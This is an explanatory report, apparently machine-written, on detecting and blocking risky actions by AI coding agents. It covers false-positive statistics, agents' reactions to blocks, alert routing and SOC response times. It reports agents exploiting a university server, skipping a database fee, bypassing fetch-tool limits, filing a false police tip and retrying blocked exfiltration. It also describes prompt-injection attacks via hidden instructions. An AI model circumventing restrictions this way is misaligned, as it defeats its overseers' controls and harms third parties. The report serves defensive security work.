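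The fault affected only customers who had the rule in block mode and had received one of four faulty updates. Customers who ran the rule in audit mode kept their shortcuts, even though the detection error was the same.

Microsoft soon issued a corrected update, but it did not restore the deleted files. Customers had to run a separate recovery script, which could recreate Start menu links for many of the affected programs but not all. The script had reached version 5.0 by 23 January. According to Microsoft's service notice, reposted by the cloud services company AppRiver (2023), the fault began at 08:51 UTC on 13 January, and the status was still "Restoring Service" a week later.

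The threshold calculation treats false blocks as separate mistakes with an average cost, but a faulty update causes the same mistake on every machine at once. If 10,000 employees each lose half an hour of work worth $50 an hour, the company loses $250,000 in a day, as much as it would from 5,000 ordinary false blocks at $50 each. A company can reduce this risk by sending detection updates to a few machines first and by favoring responses that are easy to undo. For example, a developer can retry a blocked download, but restoring a deleted file may require a recovery script.

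### What a report-only trial can measure

To avoid false blocks, Microsoft usually recommends trying a rule in audit mode first. For Defender's runtime protection for agents, it recommends starting with a small set of devices whose users actively work with agents and reviewing the alerts for one to two weeks. The customer then extends audit mode to more devices and, once the alerts have proved accurate, switches selected groups to block mode.

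Microsoft gives similar advice for ASR rules. It tells customers to put all the rules into audit mode together on a small group of devices, to see which ones are triggered by ordinary business activity. If a rule matches a legitimate program, Microsoft recommends excluding that program rather than turning the rule off or returning it to audit mode. Microsoft's portal also estimates the percentage of devices on which a rule could run in block mode without harming productivity.

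Microsoft makes an exception for three "standard protection" rules. It says customers can typically enable them with "minimal-to-no noticeable impact" on users, so a trial is usually unnecessary before blocking. This fits the threshold calculation, since a trial would find few false blocks from a rule that almost never interferes with legitimate work.

A rule blocks nothing during a trial in audit mode. For agents, Microsoft also gives every audit-mode alert the severity "Informational", so that the team can review it without treating it as an active threat. In block mode, the severity ranges from low to critical. If a real attack occurs during the trial, the team will probably respond slowly, and nearly all the harm may be done before they act. This is a reason to set an end date for the trial, especially since someone can forget to take the rule out of audit mode.

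A larger trial gives stronger evidence. Suppose a rule wrongly matches a fraction q of harmless actions. If the actions are independent, the chance of no false matches in n of them is (1 − q)^n, which is close to e^(−qn) for small q. This chance falls to 5% when qn is about 3, so a trial with no false matches in n harmless actions gives a 95% upper bound on q of about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

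To show that the false-match rate is below one in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 harmless actions without a false match. Fifteen developers whose agents each make 200 tool calls a day would reach that number in ten working days, which is within Microsoft's suggested period. Five developers would produce only 5,000 calls in five days, and the upper bound on the rate would be 0.06% if there were no false matches. At that rate, each developer could have a false block about every eight working days. One false match during the trial raises the bound to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of harmless actions, so the company would need about 47,000 actions to make the same claim.

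Even one false block in 10,000 calls is noticeable in a large company. If 1,000 developers' agents together make 200,000 calls a day, the rule would wrongly block 20 of them, which costs $1,000 a day at $50 each. With the earlier values for L and h, the rule would have to stop one theft every 45 working days to pay for itself.

Published tests are often much smaller than this. In *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney (2026) tested a guard that their employer, StackOne Technologies, developed to scan tool responses. It flagged none of 110 realistic harmless responses. They reported a false-positive rate of 0.0%, along with a more informative upper bound of 2.7% from the rule of three. If the true rate were that high, an agent that read 40 tool responses would have about a two-in-three chance of at least one false positive.

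*Parallax* (2026) describes another protective system for agents. In its default setting, the system blocked none of 50 legitimate actions, but with a sample that small, the true rate of wrongful blocks could still be as high as about 6%. In its strictest setting, it blocked 18 of the 50. A classifier trained to recognise prompt injection in text caused 14 of those blocks by mistaking ordinary actions, such as writing a file or sending an email, for attacks.

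These bounds assume that the actions are independent and resemble future work. Running the same test command 500 times gives little more evidence than running it once. A trial during two quiet weeks may also miss tools that developers use only for product releases.

A company can learn little from a short trial about p, the share of a rule's matches that are harmful. To show that p is below 0.11%, analysts would have to investigate about 2,700 matches and find every one harmless. If a rule produces 40 matches in two weeks and none is an attack, the upper bound on p is 7.5%, and blocking the rule's matches might still be well worthwhile. Seeing no attacks in a short trial is therefore weak evidence for leaving a rule in report-only mode.

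### When the estimate expires

When a company moves its developers to a new model, that model may use different commands for the same work, so 30,000 harmless calls by the old model are weak evidence of how often the rule will misfire on the new one. Sophos found this problem with a rule that was more than five years old. The rule detected an unusual way of formatting text in PowerShell, a Windows command language, because attackers used that formatting to disguise malicious commands. Coding agents then began to write harmless commands with similar formatting, and Sophos had to narrow the rule.

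The chance that a match is harmful can also change when the agent's model changes. Dingeto and Leeney tested eight models on the same 215 scenarios, each with a hidden instruction meant to misdirect the agent. Without a guard, the attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 32% of cases and against Gemini 3 Flash in 81%. They kept only scenarios that had already worked at least partly against another model, so these rates are higher than a random selection would give. But the gap is wide enough that switching between two models could plausibly double the share of matches that lead to harm.

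Agents also differ in how they behave without an attacker. In three incidents Anthropic found in its own tests, models crossed from the test environment into real systems. Sophos reports that the oldest of the three models kept attacking, while the newest stopped on its own. A company that had estimated p from the oldest model would have overestimated it for the newest, and the next model could raise or lower it again.

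Changes to the detector have the same effect. Customers who had tested the ASR rule carefully before January 2023 could still lose their shortcuts, because the faulty logic arrived in a later update. A team should repeat at least a short trial after a major change to the model, the agent's tools or the detector. Since vendors now release models every few weeks, teams may find it more practical to keep a small group of machines in report-only mode permanently and compare their matches before and after each change.

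### How an agent reacts to a block

A report-only trial can count the calls that a rule would have blocked, but it blocks nothing, so it cannot show how the agent would have responded to a block. For example, the Codex agent that tried to download a Python installer made repeated attempts and switched utilities only because Sophos' product kept blocking it. If the rule had been report-only, the log would have shown one match and a successful download.

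The harm from a false block depends partly on how the agent reacts. If the agent finds an acceptable alternative at once, its user loses almost nothing, but if it gives up, the whole task can be left undone. Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *TACT-Bench* with customer-service agents in a simulated shop. One guard applied fixed rules that the researchers had derived from the shop's policy to every call that would change a record. The other used a language model to check each such call against the policy and the conversation.

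The agents recovered more often from the rule-based guard's blocks, still reaching the correct outcome in 91.7% of episodes where it blocked something, compared with 64.6% for the language-model guard. Many of the blocks were justified, because some of these episodes involved a simulated customer trying to cheat the shop.

The language-model guard blocked an authorised call and never approved it in 101 harmless episodes (8.1%), and the agent failed its task in 100 of them. In one episode, the shop's back office had already approved a refund and the customer had confirmed the details. The guard blocked the refund three times for lack of separate proof that the shop had reviewed the claim, and the agent eventually passed the customer to a human. In report-only mode, the refund would have gone through and the trial would have recorded a single false match.

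The rule-based guard had no such failures in roughly 1,240 harmless episodes, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at about 0.24% by the rule of three. That bound is probably too low, because the episodes were variations on 23 hand-written tasks, each run with six models.

A company has to block some real actions to learn how its own agents react. It can start with a few developers who know about the experiment and can quickly override a mistaken block, then record how often the agent recovers, how often it retries and how much time each false block wastes. Those measurements would replace the guess of $50 for B, and they might also show that an agent is reaching the same result in a way that no rule covers.

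## What a block leaves for people to do

When a detector blocks a tool call, the program that runs the agent usually returns an error to the model instead of the call's result. The task stays open, and the model continues with both the error and the user's original request in its context. It may report that it cannot continue, ask the user for help, repeat the call or try another way to get the same result.

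A block can look like any other failure to the model. Missing packages and unresponsive web servers also produce errors, and a good coding agent responds by finding an alternative. The Codex agent that switched download utilities after Sophos' product blocked it may have been responding as it would to a broken link.

An agent's persistence after a block can save the task if the block was a mistake, but it is dangerous if the block was correct. An agent that has accepted a hidden instruction to send out a secrets file may find one address blocked and try another. Someone then has to judge whether the agent reached a permitted result by a different method, or the forbidden result by a method that no rule covers.

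A clear error message probably helps, because a model has less reason to try again after "Company policy forbids sending this file outside" than after "connection failed". But the model can ignore the message. After its models attacked real systems during security exercises, Anthropic edited the transcript of one incident to include stronger signs that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 recognised that real harm was now more likely, but it attacked anyway. In some of the original incidents, though, the models tried to stop the task. Anthropic considers such attacks unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything.

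### Anthropic's October 2026 review

Agents also work around restrictions during ordinary tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites and servers in ways its developers had not intended. Anthropic found these cases during a review of its models' activity that began in July, according to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (2026).

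Anthropic called most of the behaviour "persistence". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task as given. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives several examples. One model could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis, so it exploited a flaw in the university's server and ran commands there. Another, while helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project, queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. In other cases, Claude used outside services to get around limits in its own web-fetching tool.

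The fetch-tool cases most resemble a detector's block, because the restriction was built into the agent's own tools. In the university case, the agent couldn't access the university's tool and treated that as a problem to solve. These are selected examples, so they don't show the share of blocks that agents work around, which is what a security team most needs to know.

The best-known case in the review involved no block. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and used the tip form to claim that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.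 Anthropic believes the model was producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone.

The tip landed in spam and never reached an investigator. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The police say Anthropic told them on 7 October, while Anthropic says it did so on 8 October, after completing its technical review. Most of the delay therefore came before Anthropic found the tip, but reporting it took another nine or ten days. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

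A rule that held every form submission for approval would have prevented the tip, and better instructions might have too. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the review, reports that Anthropic thinks it could have avoided some failures by specifying the targets, permitted actions and network limits more clearly. But users give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so Anthropic also relies on training and on classifiers, models that sort behaviour into categories such as safe and unsafe.

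Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also built new tools, and Bot Mutiny reports that they blocked every described case in tests. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Anthropic already knew those cases when it tested the tools, and an agent that works around restrictions may not repeat the same method.

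### Blocked attempts as a warning

A blocked event is easy to ignore because the block worked, but Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* calls ignoring it a classic mistake. Security products automatically stop events such as port scans, failed logins and requests to addresses outside an approved list. SIEM systems often classify these events as purely informational, so analysts routinely pass over them. Kaspersky, a security vendor, recommends automatically raising their priority when their number spikes.

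The reason is that a block removes one attempt and leaves its cause in place. The hidden instruction may still be in the agent's context, or an intruder may still hold a stolen password. If the agent keeps trying different methods, even a very good detector will eventually miss one. Suppose it misses each new method with probability d, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n methods gets through is

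1 − (1 − d)^n

Kaspersky estimates that an agent can try 500 approaches where a human attacker might try five. If the detector misses 1% of methods, an attacker has about a 5% chance of getting through at least once in five attempts and a 99% chance in 500. If the system ends the session at the third block, the agent has only about a 3% chance of getting through before then.

Real attempts are not independent. Five hundred copies of the same forbidden command will all fail, and some actions are impossible whatever the agent tries. According to Anzenna, another security vendor, the controls that held in the Hugging Face intrusion put a capability out of the agent's reach, while those that failed depended on a person or system detecting the activity. A server with no route to the internet doesn't need a separate rule to block each way of uploading a file.

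Kaspersky uses Hugging Face as its example, claiming that the company's systems blocked numerous attempts over several days to trick a server into making requests on the attacker's behalf, and that nobody reacted. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face's first account, published on 16 July, does not mention blocked attempts and credits the detection to an AI system that correlated signals from security telemetry. Anzenna's summary of the later technical timeline partly supports Kaspersky's claim. The agent's first move was a request of this type, and it ran into a list of permitted addresses, which suggests at least one early block. This does not establish that the blocks continued for days or that staff ignored them, so the report attributes those details to Kaspersky.

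The recommendation is sound even if the example is not, but a count of blocks alone is a crude signal. A rule that ended every session at the third block would probably have stopped the Codex agent that was apparently only trying to install Python. Kaspersky's threshold of hundreds of failed logins in ten minutes across four separate systems is more selective, because legitimate work rarely reaches it. With agents, the number of systems matters more than the number of failed logins, because an agent with an expired password might retry it hundreds of times on one system.

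An alert's severity should depend on what the agent is trying to do as well as how often it is blocked. Three blocked attempts to download an installer might justify a message to the developer, but three different attempts to send a secrets file outside the company justify an urgent alert and probably automatically ending the session.

Kaspersky also suggests temporarily blocking the user or system responsible, or limiting how fast it can make requests. At one attempt a minute, 500 attempts take more than eight hours. A limit like this slows a legitimate user down somewhat and gives an analyst a chance to intervene, but it doesn't stop an attempt that succeeds early.

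### How far automatic action should reach

Ending a session is the next step up from blocking a call. A company can also automate action against a credential, a machine or every workload of the same kind. Each wider scope can prevent more harm but interrupts more people.

| Scope | What it stops | Legitimate work it interrupts | How easily people can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool call | One attempt | One step of a task | Easily, by allowing the call and retrying it |
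| The session | The agent's later calls, but not programs it has left running | One user's task | Fairly easily, though the agent may lose its context and leave work half done |
| The credential | Use of that account or key by anyone who holds it | Every person and program that relies on it | Easily after a suspension; after a revocation, someone must issue and install a replacement |
| The machine | Its contact with other systems | Everyone who uses the machine or its services | Easily after isolation; a rebuild is permanent |
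| All similar workloads | The same behaviour elsewhere, including in sessions that no rule has matched | Every team that runs such agents | Easily in technical terms, but someone must first decide that it is safe |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks its tests for a model aggressively probing or escaping the test environment, or unexpectedly obtaining internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it stops the call from running, ends the task and alerts a human. This combines the two narrowest scopes for a block, the call and the task. It suits an evaluation, which the company can usually rerun. But ending a developer's session halfway through a database change could leave the database in a worse state than finishing the change or never starting it.

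Ending the session may also leave changes in place. On the laptop that Elastic examined, the Claude Code session had set up its outside connection to survive a restart, so a responder who only closed the agent would have left that connection open.

Revoking a credential disables copies that have already left the machine, while ending a session does not. How much work this takes depends on how the company stores its credentials. Kaspersky notes that one stored object at Hugging Face contained 136 keys, so anyone who could read it could take them all, and the company would have to replace every one. During the same intrusion, the agent used a single key to register 181 devices. After revoking such a key, a responder should also check whether the registered devices still have access.

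Sometimes the company that discovers a stolen credential cannot revoke it. Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* recounts that OpenAI began revoking affected credentials on 19 July and contacted Hugging Face the next day for help with some that belonged to Hugging Face, which had already revoked them. If it had not, OpenAI's automatic systems could not have revoked them, and the response would have depended on people at the two companies reaching each other.

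The order of these actions also matters. If a system revokes a credential while the agent is still running, the agent receives another error and may look for another credential. Ending the session first, or at the same time, prevents this.

After the intrusion at Hugging Face, isolating the first machine would not have been enough, because the agent had moved into several internal clusters. The company revoked and rotated the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and tightened the rules for what could run on its clusters. It also began replacing other secrets as a precaution.

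Anthropic's suspension of internet access is an example of the widest scope. A narrower response, such as ending one session, would have made little sense because the cause was a tendency that appeared in several models and tasks. The suspension covered only evaluations, so it would not have prevented what happened in the researcher's statistics project, which was internal use. Anthropic is separately moving its internal agents to centrally managed infrastructure with stronger containment.

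The cause of a blocked action is therefore a better guide than its severity to how broad the response should be. A hidden instruction in one web page may require only ending the session, while a stolen key has to be revoked even if the attempt to use it failed. Software often cannot identify the cause from a single match, but it can take a narrow, reversible action at once and leave broader ones to a person, provided that the person has enough information to choose.

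### What the alert has to contain

Suppose a detector blocks an agent from uploading a secrets file, and the SOC receives the message "Upload blocked". An analyst could reasonably close the alert because, judging by the message, the file is safe, and the queue is full of similar notices.

To decide whether to take further action, the analyst needs the blocked call with its arguments, the user's original request and whatever the agent read just before the call. These help show whether the user wanted the upload, the agent chose it as a shortcut, or a web page prompted it. Claude Code's default export would not give the analyst enough information to tell.

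The alert should also list what the agent completed before the block. If the agent had already sent the file to another address, the block came too late and the passwords need replacing. The alert should group related blocks, including those from other sessions and machines, because ten separate notices could hide an agent that is trying one method after another.

To contain the incident, the analyst needs to know which credentials and machines the agent could use, who else depends on them, and what the system has done automatically. "Session ended, account still active" calls for a different next step from "account suspended". The alert should confirm that the block took effect, since a "deny" verdict does not always stop the request. It should also include instructions for reversing each automatic action, in case the match was false.

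If the agent has contacted an outside organisation, the alert should name it. Blocking the model's next call could not remove the false tip from the police department's records, and the police could not correct a record they did not know was false.

The first message in an alert goes out before the agent has reacted to the block. The system therefore has to keep adding to the alert afterward and raise its severity if the agent tries another route. If an analyst has already closed the alert by then, the system should reopen it.

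## How alert routing sets the response time

However complete an alert is, reading it usually takes up only a small part of the response time.

### From match to containment

Suppose an agent on a developer's laptop starts copying customer records to an outside address, and the rule that detects this only reports it. The log has to reach the detector, which may need more events before it raises an alert, and the alert then waits for an analyst. The analyst has to investigate and get permission to act before stopping the copying.

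The log delay depends on how often the laptop sends its records. If it uploads them every five minutes, the average record is two and a half minutes old when it arrives.

Correlation adds a delay when a rule needs several events. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a test of an alert engine that needed 25 events within ten seconds before sending an alert. With artificial events arriving steadily at ten a second, the engine sent its alert an average of 2.31 seconds after the first event. Nearly all of that time was spent waiting for the 25 events. If an agent made one suspicious call a second, the engine would never count 25 in ten seconds and would send no alert.

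The wait for an analyst can range from seconds to a whole weekend, depending mostly on the alert's severity and who is working.

*SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted with the SOC of a large internet company, found that analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate one high-severity alert. Even after filtering, the company had hundreds of high-priority alerts a day. At 15 minutes each, 300 alerts would take 75 hours, or more than nine eight-hour shifts.

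An analyst who is sure of the danger may still lack the authority to act. Suspending a developer's account might need the IT department's approval, and shutting down a production server might need approval from the team that runs it. The *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), by the security training organisation SANS, reported that 44% of organisations had separate teams for detection and response, and that coordination between teams was a main challenge for 55%.

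Stopping the agent may take seconds if the analyst can use a console to isolate the laptop. It takes much longer if an engineer first has to find every service that depends on a shared key. Some services also keep accepting a session for a while after an administrator revokes it.

A company gains little by speeding up the short stages. If an alert waits 55 minutes for an analyst, uploading the logs every minute instead of every five saves only two minutes on average.

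### Where severity sends an alert

Many companies send alerts to one of four destinations, depending on severity. The least urgent alerts go to a dashboard, where people see them only if they look. More urgent ones become tickets, which wait behind older or more serious tickets. A message in a chat channel can reach several people, but only if they are reading the channel, and each may assume someone else is handling it. A page rings one person's phone, and paging services can usually call someone else if that person doesn't answer.

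Elastic's own security team uses several of these routes. When its AI reviewer rates an alert as genuine with high confidence, the system can raise the alert's severity and notify analysts through Slack or PagerDuty, a paging service, depending on how critical it is. The analysts also follow a Slack channel on their phones, which makes chat a faster route than usual while they are awake.

The author of a rule usually sets its severity rating in advance, without knowing which machine or agent it will match. The rating can also become outdated. Some criminal groups break in using simple methods and then hand their access to a second group, which may install ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in incidents investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, the median time to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher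 therefore advises companies to treat routine malware alerts as high priority. A rating that was reasonable in 2022 could now leave an alert in a queue while the second group is already working.

Some vendors try to rank alerts more precisely. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) notes that large security operations centers often have hundreds of active incidents a day, in queues sorted by arrival time, coarse severity or product-specific rules. The paper's algorithm for Microsoft Defender scores an incident partly by how rare its features are across many customers. As coding agents spread, their usual false alarms should become common and rank lower, but a real theft that uses the same commands might also rank lower.

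An alert of the same severity may wait far longer at night and at weekends than during working hours. According to Dropzone AI's *SANS 2025 SOC Survey Key Findings Infographic*, 79% of SOCs operate around the clock, but few people may be on duty at any one time. SANS (2025) describes a baseline SOC as having ten full-time staff. Covering one post for all 168 hours of a week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and sickness, so ten people can keep about two on duty if they do nothing but work shifts.

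*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that companies often pay another firm to monitor alerts outside office hours. If that firm's analyst reads an alert at 3 a.m. but has no authority to suspend a developer's account, someone at the company still has to wake up and do it.

Without night cover or paging, the delay is much longer. If analysts work from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, an alert from Friday evening can wait 63 hours. An alert that arrives at a random time in the week waits an average of 14.5 hours for the office to open. Developers probably start most agents during working hours, but a long task can run overnight, when the developer isn't watching it either.

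### One analyst and a queue

Even an analyst who never goes home can fall far behind. Suppose one analyst handles an average of 12 alerts an hour, or one every five minutes, in order of arrival. The alerts arrive at random, at an average rate of *a* an hour. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from an alert's arrival until the analyst finishes with it is

60 / (12 − a) minutes

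At 6 alerts an hour, the average response time is 10 minutes, including 5 minutes of waiting. At 11 an hour, it is 60 minutes, including 55 of waiting. The wait is 11 times as long, although the number of alerts has less than doubled. At 12 or more an hour, the queue keeps growing and has no stable average.

The wait grows so sharply because an analyst cannot work ahead during a quiet spell. If six alerts arrive together after 20 minutes with none, the last still waits 25 minutes. An analyst with half of each hour free soon catches up, but one with only a twelfth of each hour free is often still working through one cluster when the next arrives.

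At 11 alerts an hour, an alert takes 60 minutes to complete on average, but about one in 20 takes more than three hours. A second analyst working at the same speed would cut the average to about six minutes. Tuning noisy rules until only six alerts an hour arrived would cut it to 10 minutes without hiring anyone.

Severity changes who waits. Suppose that of the 11 alerts an hour, an average of 0.5 are urgent and 10.5 are ordinary. The analyst takes urgent alerts first, but finishes the current alert before starting another. When an urgent alert arrives, there is an 11-in-12 chance that the analyst is busy, and in this model the current alert then needs another five minutes on average. That gives an expected delay of about 4.6 minutes. Sometimes another urgent alert is already waiting, which lengthens it slightly. With *u* urgent alerts an hour, the average waits are

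urgent: 4.6 / (1 − u/12) minutes

ordinary: 12 times the urgent wait

An urgent alert waits about 5 minutes before someone reads it, and an ordinary one about 57. If a rule's author grades a dangerous alert as ordinary, nobody reads it for most of an hour. An agent that makes a tool call every five seconds could make nearly 700 calls in that time.

A cautious author might respond by grading far more rules as urgent, but that soon defeats the purpose:

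| Urgent alerts an hour, out of 11 | Average wait for an urgent alert | Average wait for an ordinary alert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 minutes | 57 minutes |
| 5.5 | 8 minutes | 1 hour 42 minutes |
| 10 | 28 minutes | 5 hours 30 minutes |

The analyst has the same amount of work in every row. *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (2026) similarly concluded that reordering a queue of software fixes can protect a small urgent group but cannot remove the backlog.

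The model assumes that alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate, that the analyst never takes a break or changes speed, and that the queue has been running long enough to reach a steady state. It also assumes that handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most alerts take less than five minutes and a few take much longer.

Real SOCs sometimes run close to capacity. *Two Can Play That Game* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) uses a model of a SOC's first inspection stage, developed with the US Army Research Lab. Alerts arrived at random at a rate of 1,919 an hour, and the normal staff could inspect 1,920. The lab considered an average wait of more than four hours unacceptable, while the model attached no penalty to waits of up to an hour. An hour may be tolerable for a large volume of raw alerts, but it is too long when an agent is sending out files.

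In that model, the first inspection took the same time for every alert. Equal handling times halve the wait, so alerts reaching the single analyst at 11 an hour would wait about 28 minutes instead of 55. Very uneven times lengthen the wait. If 95% of alerts took two minutes and 5% took an hour, the average handling time would be slightly lower, at 4.9 minutes, but the average wait would rise to about 2 hours 45 minutes. One long investigation delays every alert behind it, which is a good reason to have a second person take over difficult cases.

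The assumption that alerts arrive independently is the weakest one for AI agents, because one agent can match many rules within seconds. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) argues that the most serious failures come from surges in alerts rather than from the usual rate. If an agent sets off 60 alerts at once and others keep arriving at 6 an hour, an analyst who handles 12 an hour will take about ten hours to clear the backlog. If the others arrive at 11 an hour, it will take about 60 hours.

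An attacker can also cause such a surge deliberately. Shah and colleagues let a simulated attacker add alerts to the queue while an AI-trained policy decided when to call in extra analysts. The policy worked at first, but the attacker found a way to use up the extra staff with relatively few alerts. Retraining the policy against that tactic fixed the problem in their tests. Grouping related alerts into one case is a simpler partial defence, since the analyst has one case to read instead of 60 alerts.

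### How fast SOCs and intruders are

Lemon's survey asked organisations how long they typically take from first detecting a confirmed threat to working out its extent or containing it. Only 3% answered seconds, down from 8% a year earlier. Another 40% answered minutes, 38% hours, 8% within a day and 5% several days. The rest did not know.

These answers probably understate response time. The question covers the time after detection, so it leaves out whatever the intruder did before that, and it concerns threats that the organisation eventually confirmed. "Minutes" could also mean two minutes or 50. Automation had not made most responses immediate. Of the organisations surveyed, 13% had fully integrated automated response and 66% had partly integrated it.

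Better figures are scarce. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) notes that there is no standard way to measure analysts' effort, and that most industry figures give elapsed time instead. An alert might take 70 minutes to close but need only 15 minutes of work, so elapsed time cannot show whether a SOC needs faster analysts or more of them. Crowley found that the most commonly reported SOC metric for ten years had been the number of incidents handled, which indicates how busy a SOC was but not how quickly it stopped each incident.

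Security companies publish more precise figures about intruders. CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the time criminals take to move from the first system they enter to others. These figures come from a vendor's own cases and mostly involve human criminals, sometimes with AI tools, so they are only a rough guide to agents. Set beside the speeds of analysts, they show how little time there can be:

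| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Median hand-off to a second criminal group (Kutscher) | 22 seconds |
| Fastest breakout in 2025 (CrowdStrike) | 27 seconds |
| Start of data theft in one intrusion (CrowdStrike) | Within 4 minutes |
| Analyst's work on one high-severity alert (Li and colleagues) | 10 to 20 minutes |
| Average breakout in 2025 (CrowdStrike) | 29 minutes |
| Average wait for an ordinary alert in the queueing example | 57 minutes |

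An analyst who starts investigating an alert immediately can often finish before an average breakout, but usually can't if they reach the alert after 57 minutes. Nobody could finish investigating before the fastest breakouts.

The Hugging Face intrusion gives a rough measure of how fast an agent acts. Elastic reports about 17,600 reconstructed actions over 9–13 July 2026. Even averaged over five full days, that is about 147 an hour, or 140 during the average wait for an ordinary alert. Rapid7's *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026) argues that agents remove the pauses that human intruders usually leave between stages of an attack, pauses that responders have relied on. Intrusions were already getting faster. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite the security company Palo Alto Networks' finding that data theft in the fastest quarter of attacks became four times as fast within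 a year.

### Elastic's AI triage

AI triage can shorten both the wait and the investigation, because software can start on many alerts at once. Elastic says its security team cut triage from 30 minutes to under three minutes this way.

The system starts with ordinary database queries. Elastic's engineers tag each detection rule with the checks that apply to it. For alerts from sources such as cloud accounts and GitHub, the system runs up to 16 queries to see whether the activity came from a known company address, and closes the alert if any query finds a match. For the remaining alerts, it then gathers context from more than 20 sources, including the user's job, recent logins and other alerts from the previous 72 hours.

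A language model with a narrow task reads this context and gives a verdict. If the model is highly confident that the alert is a false positive, the system closes the alert, typically within a minute. Otherwise the system opens a case and sends it to specialised agents, such as one for macOS laptops that has 120 seconds to reconstruct what happened. These agents are instructed not to judge whether the activity was malicious. A final agent reads the whole case and writes a verdict, a timeline and recommended actions for the analyst.

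The three minutes cover only the time until the case is ready. A person may still have to open it, decide what to do and get permission. The comparison with 30 minutes is also loose, because that figure is Elastic's typical minimum for an experienced analyst to gather context on a complex alert. For an alert that the first model can close, Elastic puts the manual work at 15 minutes or more. It gives no sample size or spread for any of these times.

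The quick queries could wrongly close alerts about a company's own agents. One of them closes an alert if a low-risk login came from the same internet address in the past 24 hours. If an agent on a developer's laptop misuses a cloud account, its address will match the one from the developer's genuine login, so this check could close the alert before any model or person sees it. Engineers can prevent this if they remember to leave the check off rules that cover agents. Elastic warns that the routing depends on up-to-date tags and that the system can miss cases a person would catch.

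Fast verdicts also help little if they are wrong. Elastic reported in a follow-up that its AI's verdicts at first matched the analysts' conclusions only about 60% of the time. Analysts stopped reading the summaries because reading a wrong one took longer than doing the triage themselves. Agreement rose to 92% after Elastic gave the AI the written investigation guide for each rule, information about the user from the personnel system, and the outcomes of cases under the same rule from the past 30 days.

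Agreement is an imperfect measure of accuracy because analysts can now accept the AI's verdict and close a case with one click, and some may do so without checking. It also combines two very different errors, missed attacks and false alarms. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports both the share of attacks that a system wrongly dismisses and the share of alerts it sends to analysts. A system that dismissed every alert would create no work for analysts but miss every attack, and it would still score very well on overall accuracy when nearly all alerts are harmless.

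Elastic has since let its AI close 12% of cases on its own. Because no analyst investigates those cases, someone has to review a sample to check the AI's conclusions. Li and colleagues reviewed ten cases a day, 980 in all, from their own AI investigator, which took less than four minutes per alert. They found that more than 96% of its investigations succeeded. The company's older AI tool had reported a high success rate, but a manual audit found that the rate was 64.7%.

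The AI investigator in *SIR-Bench* (2026) caught 461 of 475 real attacks (97%) and correctly rejected 73.4% of false alarms. *SIR-Bench* reports that human analysts under time pressure typically catch 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. Those human figures come from general operational data rather than a test on the same cases, so the AI's advantage is uncertain.

If that AI filtered the 11 alerts an hour in the queueing example, and nearly all were false alarms, about 2.9 an hour would reach the analyst. The average time to completion would fall from 60 minutes to under seven. But the remaining alerts would probably be the difficult ones. If each took 15 minutes instead of five, the average would rise back to about 56 minutes. To keep most of the gain, the AI has to prepare the remaining cases well enough for the analyst to decide quickly, as Elastic's system tries to do.

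Crowley's survey of security operations centers found that 79% of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. An analyst who pastes an alert into a chatbot may investigate it faster, but this doesn't shorten the time the alert has already spent in the queue.

### Harm that is over before anyone can respond

Suppose an agent sends a secrets file outside the company. Even if the log arrives at once, the rule matches immediately, and an analyst with full authority is waiting for that alert, the investigation still takes minutes. The file is gone before the analyst has read the alert's title, so neither hiring more analysts nor using AI triage that takes three minutes would stop the leak.

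This is the best argument for blocking, and it applies to any quick, irreversible action, such as deleting a database that has no backup, publishing private customer records or sending money to an account that a thief empties at once. For these actions, the threshold calculation can favour blocking even if most matches are false. A company that only reports such an action in effect accepts the loss and investigates afterwards.

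The argument does not cover every quick action, because the harm may come later. A stolen password does no damage until someone uses it. If a thief first tries it the next day, an analyst who revokes it within an hour prevents all the harm, but if an automated program tries it ten seconds after the theft, the analyst is too late. An analyst cannot prevent harm this way when customer records are stolen, because no one can revoke them.

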